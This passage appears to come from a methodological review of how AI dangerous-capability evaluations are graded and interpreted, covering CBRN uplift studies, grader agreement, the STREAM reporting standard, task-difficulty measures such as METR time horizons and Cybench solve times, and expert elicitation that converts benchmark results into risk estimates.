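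| Field | Plans written or revised with the model | Rated expert-level or better | Material uplift confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | No |
| Biological | 94 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological results show why a high rating isn't evidence of uplift. Experts rated almost the same share of the content as expert-level in both fields, but only the radiological plans met the test for material uplift. Experts judged only the plans made with the model on this measure, so nobody can tell how much of the 69% participants could have achieved with a search engine.

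For the radiological finding, Gupta and colleagues describe significant generative uplift in the technical scores, but their written results don't explicitly report the revisionist improvement that their rule also requires. Amazon responded to the finding by adding training data aimed at the problem and updating its content filters, and it reports that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when tested again.

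### What averaging and adjudication do to disagreement

Suppose three experts score an answer 2, 8 and 9 out of 10 for accuracy, and the first has noticed a serious error that the others missed. The combined score depends on the rule:

| Rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Average of all three | 6.3 |
| Median | 8 |
| Median after discarding scores more than 2.5 points from the first median | 8.5 |
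| Lowest score | 2 |

With a cut-off of 8, the answer passes under the second and third rules and fails under the others. Discarding outliers makes the result worse here, because the only expert who is right gave the outlying score. If that low score were a typing mistake, discarding it would improve the result.

Under Amazon's rule, the result would depend on who graded first. If three experts' ratings were 2, 8 and 9, and the two highest raters graded first, their ratings would be close enough that no adjudicator would join, and the average would be 8.5. If the experts who gave 2 and 8 graded first, the third would join as adjudicator and the average would be 6.3. The adjudicator adds a rating but doesn't decide who is right. The rule also misses mistakes that both graders share, because it responds only to disagreement.

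Averaging reduces random error, such as one expert being a little stricter than another. It works less well when experts disagree about facts. Scores of 2 and 8 have the same average as two scores of 5, but the gap between 2 and 8 suggests that the answer needs another look. RAND's meeting let experts reconsider such answers together, at the risk that the most persuasive person would prevail.

Amazon's two groups of experts sometimes disagreed widely. For biological plans, technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, while operational experts put it at 19.6%. One of the study's secondary tests compared these estimates with a 4% threshold based on past plots. Gupta and colleagues used the lower estimate, so the plans stayed below the threshold. A simple average, about 11%, would have exceeded it.

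Both groups were estimating the whole plan's chance of success, so one of them must have been badly wrong on average. There is a case for using the lower number, because operational experts may not notice errors in the biology, and a plan that fails technically can't succeed. The paper doesn't report how often adjudicators stepped in or any chance-corrected measure of agreement.

When only one expert grades a test, there are no other scores to disagree with, so there is no information about reliability. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a study in which one expert applied a scoring guide from Nemesys Insights to 20 plans. Ten participants had used the Beam model and ten had used a rival, Kimi K3. The report concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, while noting the small sample and an outlier. The comparison doesn't support this conclusion because no group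 worked with public tools alone, so both models could have helped a great deal.

### Judging plans that nobody carried out

Nobody tried to carry out the plans in Gupta and colleagues' study, so the experts' estimates are "projective rather than empirically grounded". Gupta and colleagues regard this as the study's most fundamental limitation, and add that researchers can't ethically remove it and have to look for better substitute measures. The Beam report acknowledges a similar limitation, which is that its grading doesn't show whether participants had the necessary laboratory skills or whether the procedures would work. Laboratory trials on safe tasks can test some of these skills, but not a whole attack.

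Past attacks provide a rough check on the experts' probabilities. In the database that Gupta and colleagues used, attackers used an agent in 214 of 387 chemical plots, and 11 of those 214 (about 5%) caused at least 100 casualties. The technical experts gave the study's chemical plans, on average, an 11% chance of delivering the weapon and the same chance of causing mass casualties, as if nearly every delivery would cause mass casualties.

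These figures aren't directly comparable, because every plan in the study aimed at mass casualties and many past attackers may have been less ambitious. Still, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on what the experts' percentages mean, and Gupta and colleagues describe no seed questions that could have tested the experts' statistical accuracy. The comparison between plans with and without the model is less vulnerable to this problem, because if an expert overestimates every plan by a similar amount, the difference between the groups hardly changes.

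### The STREAM reporting standard

Readers can weigh expert grades only if developers explain how they obtained the grades. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partially meets. Some criteria are alternatives, so a test with expert graders and a human baseline has to meet 23 of the 28.

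These are the main requirements for grading:

| Subject | Minimum | Needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key or scoring guide | Who wrote it and their qualifications | Any independent checks, and the treatment of ambiguous questions |
| Human graders | Qualifications and affiliations | Number of graders and how the developer recruited them |
| Grading process | Instructions, and whether grading was blind | Graders per answer, and the rule for settling disagreements |
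| Agreement between graders | Whether it was high | A suitable statistic, such as kappa |
| Automated grader | Whether anyone checked it against experts or another automated grader | The level of agreement, and how much of the test the check covered |

Developers should also report who took the test for an expert baseline, how those people were recruited, what they scored, and how their test differed from the model's. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why and offer another comparison. All of this must be in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for an expert baseline that the test's creators published elsewhere unless its own report repeats it.

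Knowing who checked an answer key matters most when outsiders can't check the key themselves. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), an OpenAI paper, describes a tacit-knowledge test whose answers may require contacting the researchers who wrote relevant papers or knowing people in the field, so readers can't verify the key from published sources. McCaslin and colleagues let developers withhold dangerous details from the public if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, confirms in the report that the developer showed it those details.

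At the standard's minimum level, a developer can earn half a point just by stating that agreement between graders was high, without giving a number. The criteria cover only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it well. McCaslin and colleagues say that nobody should use the score to decide whether a model is safe.

The grading criteria in STREAM's first version are a useful comparison for Amazon's study, although that version doesn't fully cover human studies. Gupta and colleagues report the number and qualifications of their graders, the instructions, the blinding and the rule for handling disagreements. Their main omission is a measure of how closely the graders agreed, which would show how much to trust the averages.

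According to Gupta and colleagues, no model report met all of STREAM's criteria. This doesn't show how far short the reports fell, since a report that missed one criterion would count the same as one that missed 20. Scores can also depend on who assigns them. McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two reports with a near-final version of STREAM, then clarified its wording based on the scorers' feedback.

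### What developers disclose

Missing details can make a published threshold impossible to interpret. In 2025, Anthropic tested how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire bioweapons. Participants with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic said a fivefold improvement would indicate significant additional risk. Ho and Berg point out that five times 25% is 125%, which is impossible if 100% is the maximum. Anthropic published neither the scoring guide nor the range of possible scores. Knowing the range would hardly help an attacker, so security is a poor explanation for leaving it out.

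In the table that Gupta and colleagues compiled, Opus 4 achieved a 2.53-fold improvement, or a score of about 63%, with only eight to ten people per condition. A ratio like this is sensitive to the baseline. If the internet group had scored 30%, the same 63% would have been a 2.1-fold improvement.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is more informative about grading. OpenAI wrote long-answer biology questions and detailed scoring guides with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and used its o1-preview model to grade the answers. It checked the grader against "a trusted biosecurity expert" and adjusted both the scoring guide and the grader based on the expert's feedback. The description doesn't include the level of agreement between the grader and the expert. If OpenAI measured agreement on the same answers it used for the adjustments, the result would be too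 favorable. One expert's approval also can't show whether other specialists would have given the same marks.

Newer disclosures include some of the information STREAM recommends reporting. OpenAI reports how many experts set the baselines for two of its biology tests and uses the 80th-percentile expert score as the threshold for one of them, TroubleshootingBench. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports the split among its three chemistry experts, which an average would have hidden.

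The main issue with Google's biological risk testing in mid-2025 was how little of it used expert graders. Ho and Berg found that automatically graded question sets made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological risk tests, compared with 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. STREAM's criteria for human graders don't apply to such tests, so the main things to check are the answer key and the human baseline. Ho and Berg couldn't find anything published by xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek about biological risk tests.

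## Expert difficulty ratings compared with measured difficulty

The same score can be alarming or trivial, depending on how hard the items are. Common measures of an item's difficulty are specialists' opinions, the share of people who solve it, the time people take, and the share of AI models that solve it. These measures can conflict. For example, sorting 5,000 dried beans by color takes hours, but almost anyone can do it. Wrong answer keys distort both solve rates by making easy items look hard.

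### The Angoff method

Educational testers have studied difficulty judgments for decades because they need them to set pass marks. In the method that the psychologist William Angoff described in 1971, each judge imagines candidates who only just deserve to pass and estimates what share of them would answer each item correctly. The pass mark is the sum of the judges' average estimates for each item. If the averages for a three-item exam are 90%, 60% and 30%, the pass mark is 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.8 out of 3, or 60%.

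Examiners can check the estimates afterward against the answers of real candidates who scored close to the pass mark. The correlation between estimated and real pass rates shows whether the judges ranked the items correctly by difficulty, but not whether the pass mark is right, because estimates that are 20 points too low on every item still correlate perfectly with the real rates.

Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability to Estimate Item Difficulty*, tested 26 teachers under favorable conditions by asking them to estimate how their own students would do on their school district's science test. The teachers were not very accurate about the whole group, and were even less accurate about borderline students, whose performance judges must estimate in the Angoff method.

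Discussion doesn't seem to make judges' estimates of difficulty more accurate. Clauser, Harik and colleagues (2009) had judges estimate pass rates, discuss their differences and revise. The estimates moved closer to each other but not to the real pass rates. They did improve when judges saw data on how candidates had performed. But in a separate study of a medical licensing exam, Clauser, Mee and colleagues (2009) gave judges false data for some items, and the judges changed their estimates substantially whether the data were true or false. An estimate revised to fit the data is therefore weak evidence of the judge's own insight into difficulty.

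Builders of CBRN tests have even less information to work with. They can't give their judges data on borderline attackers, and specialists who rarely work with novices may know less about them than teachers know about their students.

### First solve time

Hacking tests often come from competitions, which produce records of real attempts. Cybench, a widely used test, has 40 challenges from four competitions. It measures difficulty by first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve a challenge. These times range from under five minutes to over 24 hours.

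In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report from the risk research group SaferAI, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use first solve time as a reasonable but noisy stand-in for difficulty. They point out that a task can take a long time because it is tedious, like sorting beans, and that first solve time reflects the fastest team rather than an average one.

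The fastest time also depends on how many teams enter. Suppose a typical team needs an hour for a challenge, and about two-thirds of teams take between 30 minutes and two hours. If the times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the fastest of ten teams will take about 21 minutes, and the fastest of 1,000 will take about six. The challenge is equally hard in both competitions, but its first solve time is more than three times as long in the small one. Comparing first solve times from different competitions, as Cybench does, can therefore be misleading.

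This matters for the "time horizon", a popular measure of AI ability from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied the measure to five hacking tests and found a horizon of six minutes for the best models. Peters estimated how long other competition tasks would take mainly from first solve times. When a commenter objected that these times represent the fastest team, Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason why the horizons were so much shorter than METR's for software.

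*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), published a few weeks earlier, entered AI agents in a hacking competition and compared them with a more ordinary reference group, the median participant. The agents could solve challenges that took the median participant about an hour, ten times the horizon that Peters found. The tasks and agents also differed, so the reference group may explain only part of the gap.

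Solve rates from such a competition also depend on which teams the organizers count. Of the 8,129 teams that registered, only 3,994 solved at least one challenge, and many of the others may never have tried. The best AI agent was in the top 10% of all registered teams but only the top 21% of those 3,994.

### Ranking tasks without a difficulty figure

BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws from bug bounty programs, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. It has no first solve times. The size of the bounty is an obvious substitute, but Murray and colleagues found that bounties and similar figures don't always match the tasks' relative difficulty. They needed an order of difficulty for their estimates of cyberattack risk, so they had a language model rank the tasks in four ways:

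1. Give each task a difficulty score.
2. Estimate how long a human would take.
3. Repeatedly pick the easiest remaining task and remove it.
4. Repeatedly pick the hardest remaining task and remove it.

They merged the four rankings with a Borda count, a voting method that turns positions into points. With three items, the easiest gets 0 points, the middle one 1 and the hardest 2. Here is an invented example with three things to bake:

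| Ranking | Pancakes | Loaf | Croissants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty score | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Estimated time | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Picking the easiest | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Picking the hardest | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 1 | 4 | 7 |

The merged order, from easiest to hardest, is pancakes, loaf, croissants. The loaf ranked hardest by time, perhaps because its dough needs hours to rise, but the other rankings outweighed that one. The points show only the order, since croissants could be slightly harder than a loaf or ten times harder and the total could still be 7 to 4.

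A Borda count reduces random errors, but it can't remove a mistake that all four rankings share. If the language model misunderstands what makes a flaw hard to exploit, it may misplace the task every time. Murray and colleagues therefore asked a cybersecurity expert to rank some of the tasks and compared the expert's ranking with the automated one. They report a high correlation between expert and automated rankings in their companion methods paper, which describes the same procedure without the time estimates.

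The companion paper gives Kendall's W as an example of a suitable measure of agreement. W runs from 0 to 1, but with only two rankings, a value of 0.5 means they are unrelated. A W of 0.8 would then indicate weaker agreement than it seems to, because it corresponds to an ordinary rank correlation of 0.6.

A bigger problem is that the check compares the language model's opinion with the expert's. The companion paper defines a task's difficulty by the share of models that solve it, which neither ranking measures. Solve rates would not have helped much at the time. The best BountyBench score that Murray and colleagues cite is 12.5%, or five tasks out of 40, so most tasks would have tied for hardest. Now that models are much stronger, solve rates could provide a better test of the ranking.

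### Time estimates and measured times

METR has published the most data on how long people take to complete tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used over 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals, totaling 2,529 hours. The attempts covered 148 of the 169 tasks, and METR's researchers estimated the times for the other 21.

METR summarizes each task with the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For attempts of 10 and 90 minutes, this is √(10 × 90) = 30 minutes, whereas the ordinary average is 50. One very slow person affects the geometric mean less than the ordinary average.

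Kwa and colleagues also directly compared estimates with measured times. SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software problems, groups tasks by how long annotators judged they would take. METR had people attempt four tasks from the "under 15 minutes" category, and the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean is 33 minutes, more than eight times the 3.9 minutes that METR would otherwise have assigned to this category. Two tasks from the one-to-four-hour category each took between two and three hours, as predicted.

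Six tasks are too few to establish how large the errors usually are. The annotators were also imagining an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors had not done this, and learning the code adds proportionally more time to a short task than to a long one. So the annotators may have been right about the engineer they had in mind.

Even so, the choice of task times strongly affects conclusions about AI progress. Claude 3 Opus, an early and fairly weak model, had a time horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks but only 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. The stronger o1 had horizons of 39 minutes on METR's tasks and 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. If the time labels on easy tasks are too short, weak models look worse than they are, and progress looks faster. Horizons appeared to double about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143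 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks.

METR now relies more on expert estimates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes METR's newer set of 228 tasks. People typically made about four attempts per task, but METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

The share of estimates is even higher for hacking tasks. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that it has timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in its main cyber set and uses expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks last eight hours or more, and AISI has few human times for those. Long tasks are most needed for testing the newest models, which solve nearly all the shorter ones. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks on every attempt.

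AISI also has longer exercises in which a model attacks a simulated company network. It puts one of them at roughly 20 hours for a human expert, but this is an estimate too, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The same article describes 70 AISI tasks in four difficulty levels. These levels rank the tasks but, unlike completion times, don't show how much harder one level is than the next.

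The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes another large study, by the research firm Lyptus Research, which involved 291 tasks and ten security professionals. To match METR's four attempts per task, each professional would have had to make about 116 attempts, some lasting hours.

### Hard for people and hard for models

Across METR's original tasks, the logarithm of the time humans take accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates. But these tasks take humans from one second to 30 hours, and over such a wide range even a crude measure will predict success well.

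Nguyen and Fithian found that among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for models. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 to 30 minutes with much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours requires, although both are tenfold increases. One possible reason is that much of the time people spend on short tasks has nothing to do with difficulty. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

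Outside software development, how hard a task is for people can be a poorer guide to how hard it is for AI agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of how well agents use ordinary computer programs, compares agents' results with estimated times for skilled users. Of the tasks that should be hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents. But of the tasks that should be easy for people, only 11.1% were easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard. Many of these tasks depend on reading the screen accurately and interacting with it, which people do almost without noticing.

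Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, worked in the other direction and inferred human times from models' results. They used item response theory, a standard method in educational testing, which estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Among METR's tasks, humans took about 2.26 times as long for each one-unit increase in b.

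The formula corrects a flaw in raw solve rates, which depend on which models attempted a task. METR's results include models as old as GPT-2 and GPT-3, while mostly newer models had attempted Cybench. Cybench tasks therefore have high solve rates for their difficulty, and when Liu and colleagues predicted human times from raw solve rates, their predictions were much too short.

Liu and colleagues found that the full method's predictions fell between half and double the actual first solve time for 92.3% of the Cybench tasks they checked. But R² was only 0.45, so either the few misses were large or most of the tasks had similar solve times. They also left out every task that no model had solved, so the method is untested on the hardest tasks, which matter most for a dangerous capability threshold.

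They also asked two language models to estimate the human times from the task descriptions. The models got the rough order of the Cybench tasks right but consistently overestimated the times. This is mildly encouraging for the BountyBench ranking, which depends only on the order.

### Weak expert baselines

The reliability of a measured difficulty depends on the people who attempted the item, and there are often very few of them. If six of 12 specialists solve an item, the 95% confidence interval for the true solve rate runs from about 25% to 75%. If none of the 12 solve it, as many as a fifth of all such specialists might still be able to. Measured times are also imprecise when there are few attempts. If individual times typically differ from the average by a factor of two, the geometric mean of four attempts could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and a single attempt by a factor of four.

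The people attempting the tasks also need a reason to keep trying. METR paid contractors bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. This gave them an incentive to guess, or to give up on a hard task and move to one where they could expect to earn more. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon of only about an hour and a half for the contractors, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low.

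Low effort can bias results in either direction. If a developer sets its threshold at the experts' average score, unmotivated experts lower the threshold and a model will pass it too soon. METR's times have the opposite bias because they leave out failed attempts. If two people solve a task in an hour and two others give up after four hours, METR would rate it as a one-hour task, though a typical person would need longer. The rating therefore understates the ability of any model that solves the task. Kwa and colleagues expect this bias to be largest for the longest tasks, which people fail most often.

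Expertise also depends on familiarity with the specific work, not just on job title. METR compared how long its own staff and outside contractors took to solve several problems from software that the staff maintain. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Adding simple comments to ten files, for example, took a staff member five minutes and a contractor 93. Models failed this problem in about 30 attempts, which is surprising if difficulty is measured by the staff member's time but not if it is measured by the contractor's. The contractors also graded less consistently than the staff. Their scores for the same solutions had correlations of 50% to 60%, compared with about 90% for the staff.

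A baseline also goes out of date when people get better tools. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a study in which novices and technical users had eight hours and the help of chatbots from August 2025. Both groups found the harder hacking challenges very difficult. With newer AI agents, people with no security expertise can now solve all of them. A low human solve rate is therefore meaningful only if the test's report states which tools people had.

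### Measurement and opinion in current tests

The difficulty figures for well-known CBRN and cyber tests have very different foundations:

| Test | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | Scores of 36 virologists | Measured |
| TroubleshootingBench | Scores of 12 scientists | Measured, small sample |
| OpenAI's protein test | Threshold informed by a survey of 14 experts | Opinion |
| Cybench | First solve time | Measured, fastest team only |
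| BountyBench | SaferAI's merged ranking | Language model's opinion, with one expert's check |
| AISI's main cyber set | Hours of expert time | Over a third measured, the rest estimated |

Some cyber tests rate tasks by the skill they are designed to require. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, from the security company Irregular, describes a "hard" tier of tasks intended to require advanced or expert skills. Models' success rate on this tier rose from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late fall. This is clear evidence of progress, but the "hard" label alone doesn't show how many human experts could do as well.

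Cyber tests usually have a difficulty figure for each task, even if it is only an estimate, but the human scores that developers cite for biology tests are mostly averages over a whole test. Virologists' low average on VCT shows that the test is hard for them, but not which items they found hardest. Without results for individual items, it is unclear whether a model that scores 40% solved mainly items that many virologists also get right or many that almost none of them do.

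## Expert estimates of what a passed test implies

The difficulty of a test item doesn't show how much more likely an attack becomes once a model can solve it. Regulators increasingly want to know this. The European Union's Code of Practice calls on developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods to model risk, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code doesn't define the term and that researchers don't agree on what it should mean. A few groups have asked panels of specialists to turn test results into probabilities.

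### Five hacking tasks and one attack step

SaferAI ran a small pilot of this kind in cybersecurity. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical criminal group that tricks its way into a large American company's systems, installs malware, then steals data or demands a ransom. The experts judged only whether the group succeeds in creating and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put the chance of this at 25% without AI, and the experts received that figure as a baseline.

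The experts then looked at five Cybench tasks in order of first solve time. For each one, they estimated the criminals' chance of success if that task were the hardest their language model could solve. They had to assume that the earlier steps of the attack had worked and that the criminals had full access to the model, so its safeguards did not affect the estimates.

The workshop followed the IDEA protocol at high speed. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read a description and give an estimate, five minutes to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half minutes to revise. SaferAI had invited 20 people, and seven stayed to the end. Murray and colleagues excluded the answers of two who had misread the question. Here are the average revised estimates of the five experts with published answers for every task, three from Group A and two from Group B:

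| Hardest task the model can solve | First solve time | Group A | Group B | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time raised the criminals' chances from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise them to 40–65%. Claude Mythos Preview has since completed even AISI's longest hacking tasks, so the bottom rows are now the relevant ones.

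Part of the upward trend may come from the study's design. Some experts said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty inclined them to raise their estimate each time. The question was also imprecise. Experts asked whether the model could solve the task once or reliably, how good the company's defenses were, and how long the criminals had. They gave their estimates under slightly different assumptions.

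### Two readings of the same result

By the last task, the lowest estimate in Group A was 70% and the highest in Group B was 38%. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve very hard problems would help them a lot. Group B reasoned that hacking competitions pose isolated puzzles, whereas real malware involves many connected problems at once. They also reasoned that few criminals know how to get the best results from a model.

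The groups disagreed about whether solving a puzzle is good evidence of skill at the real job. They had no reason to disagree about what the model could do, because the question specified it. Their dispute is about the test's validity, so a better answer key or a more precise solve time wouldn't settle it. Murray and colleagues call this problem the "inference gap". They argue that more competition-style puzzles won't help, and recommend tests closer to real attacks, including trials that measure uplift directly.

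Discussion probably contributed to the split. On the last task, one Group B expert wrote that the discussion had led them to think more about whether the puzzle resembled a real network and less about whether it was hard. In Group A, one expert's estimate for the fourth task rose from 40% to 55% after discussing it with two colleagues whose initial estimates were 55% and 60%.

But the split may have existed from the start. On the first task, before the groups had discussed any tasks, the two lowest of the five estimates already came from Group B. SaferAI had assigned people to groups to separate colleagues from the same organization, without regard to their opinions. If the assignment was otherwise random, there was a one in ten chance that the two lowest estimates would both come from the group of two. That is unlikely but not remarkable, so nobody can tell how much of the final gap came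 from discussion.

Having two groups was useful because a single group might have settled on one of the two readings, and the result would have looked like agreement. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) also uses the published answers, comparing them with the estimates of simulated experts.

### Fifty estimates per expert

SaferAI's second panel, part of the December 2025 study that ranked the BountyBench tasks, considered a scenario covering a whole ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The risk depended on ten quantities: the number of criminal groups, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each of six steps, the ransom, and the victim's recovery costs.

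Each expert estimated all ten for five levels of AI ability (50 estimates in total). The panel again followed the IDEA protocol, so each expert gave two rounds of best guesses and ranges, with written reasons. The process takes weeks or months, so Murray and colleagues used human experts for only one of their nine scenarios and language models for the rest.

Many of the arguments at the meeting had little to do with technical skill. Some experts doubted that AI would bring many new groups into ransomware, because victims take a threat seriously only if it comes from a name they know. Others thought that existing groups might not want to attack more often, because that could attract attention.

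One of the most disputed steps was getting the victim to pay. Some experts thought a model that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating. Others replied that developers now train models heavily on technical subjects, so the two abilities are less closely linked than before. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests negotiation, so the experts had to extrapolate from results on other skills, which many found hard.

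The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew with the difficulty of the task, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. The experts may have been less sure what the most capable models would mean for crime, but Murray and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, which is that a probability can't exceed 100%. If a step already succeeds 60% of the time, no expert can raise that estimate by more than two-thirds, whereas an estimate of 200 attackers could rise to 2,000. The narrower spread on probabilities therefore doesn't show that the experts understood them better.

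A few answers look like mistakes. One expert's estimate was only a third of the baseline without AI, and the expert seems to have overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI ability. This could be carelessness, or the expert may have believed that none of the tasks was relevant to that part of the attack.

### Closeness to the group is not accuracy

Murray and colleagues also checked whether the experts' uncertainty was reasonable. For each expert, they compared the width of the ranges with the distance between the expert's best guesses and the group's average, on the idea that someone who is far from equally well-informed colleagues should be less confident and give a wider range. The rank correlation between the two is 1 if an expert's ranges always widen as the distance grows, and about 0 if they are unrelated. It ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts,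 with an average of 0.38.

This correlation doesn't test the experts against the truth, because the true values don't appear anywhere in the calculation. Suppose a baker estimates the percentage of unsold loaves at three shops:

| | Shop 1 | Shop 2 | Shop 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's average | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Baker's best guess | 11 | 24 | 40 |
| Baker's range | 9 to 13 | 20 to 28 | 30 to 50 |
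| True figure | 30 | 50 | 5 |

The baker's range widens with distance from the group, so the correlation is 1, yet all three ranges miss the true figure. Another baker who was exactly right every time, and most confident where the group was most wrong, would have a correlation of −1. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that all nine experts might be far from the true values.

The correlation is hard to interpret even as a measure of self-awareness. The experts chose how confident to be in each range, and the published description of the calculation mentions no adjustment for this or for the different units. If the calculation combined percentages with dollar amounts, the much larger widths and distances for the dollar amounts would by themselves produce a positive correlation.

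Testing the experts against the truth would take seed questions like those in Cooke's classical model, and SaferAI's panel had none.

### Epidemic risk and a virology test

Cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of records of break-ins and known flaws. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that biosecurity experts have no comparable database and must reason about attacks that have never happened, which makes it more important to train them in estimating probabilities and to bring out their disagreements.

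The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* is the largest study of this kind in biology. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again assuming each of 13 hypothetical levels of AI ability. The experts' median estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on VCT, the virology troubleshooting test. The generalists gave similar answers.

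Another question from the study makes the 1.5% hard to interpret. When the experts assumed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, their median was 1.25%. That would be a direct and very large increase in what people can do, whereas VCT consists only of questions about laboratory work. The VCT result should therefore imply much less risk, but the experts' median for it was slightly higher.

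A possible explanation is that the experts were imagining everything else that a model with such a score could do. Most of them expected AI to reach this level between 2030 and 2040, so they may have pictured a model from the 2030s that was far more capable in every way. But OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey. If the experts did picture such a model, their 1.5% estimate doesn't apply to o3.

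A later survey also suggests that a model's passing the test doesn't justify simply replacing 0.3% with 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the institute asked 77 people, some months after o3's result, about the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median was again 0.3%, even though the definition also covered outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. This was a different panel, and some members may not have known about the result or may have expected new safeguards. In the first study, the experts thought that protecting the models against misuse and requiring screening of synthetic DNA orders would together bring the 1.25% back down to 0.4%.

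The 77 people's estimates of the risk differed widely. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, which is 200 times as high.

### Predictions that could be checked

The 77 people also predicted the outcome of a trial in which novices attempted three laboratory tasks, some with the internet alone and some with language models as well. The median prediction was that 27% of the novices with language models would complete all three. Only 5.2% did, slightly fewer than the 6.6% in the internet-only group. The virologists' median prediction was the least accurate, at 40%, while the generalist forecasters' was 16%. The differences between the types of forecaster weren't statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that forecasting experience helps more than knowledge of virology.

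The institute's first panel expected AI to take much longer than it did to match virologists on VCT. Its second panel expected AI to help novices in the laboratory much more than the models of mid-2025 did.

Some virologists are more cautious about computer-based evidence. Most participants interviewed for *Virologist Opinions* said that it would take laboratory data to show that an AI model could design a new pathogen, and none suggested that computer results alone would be enough. The interviewers didn't ask everyone this question, and designing a pathogen is a different skill from troubleshooting, but the reasoning resembles that of SaferAI's Group B.

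After learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 people answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. They also estimated the risk if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded at the laboratory work with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate for that case was about 0.7%, less than half of the first panel's figure for a high score on VCT.

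The estimates were closer together in the second survey. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that new information produced more consensus, but the participants had also seen each other's forecasts, and in Dalkey's experiments that alone was enough to bring answers together.

### GovAI's conversion model

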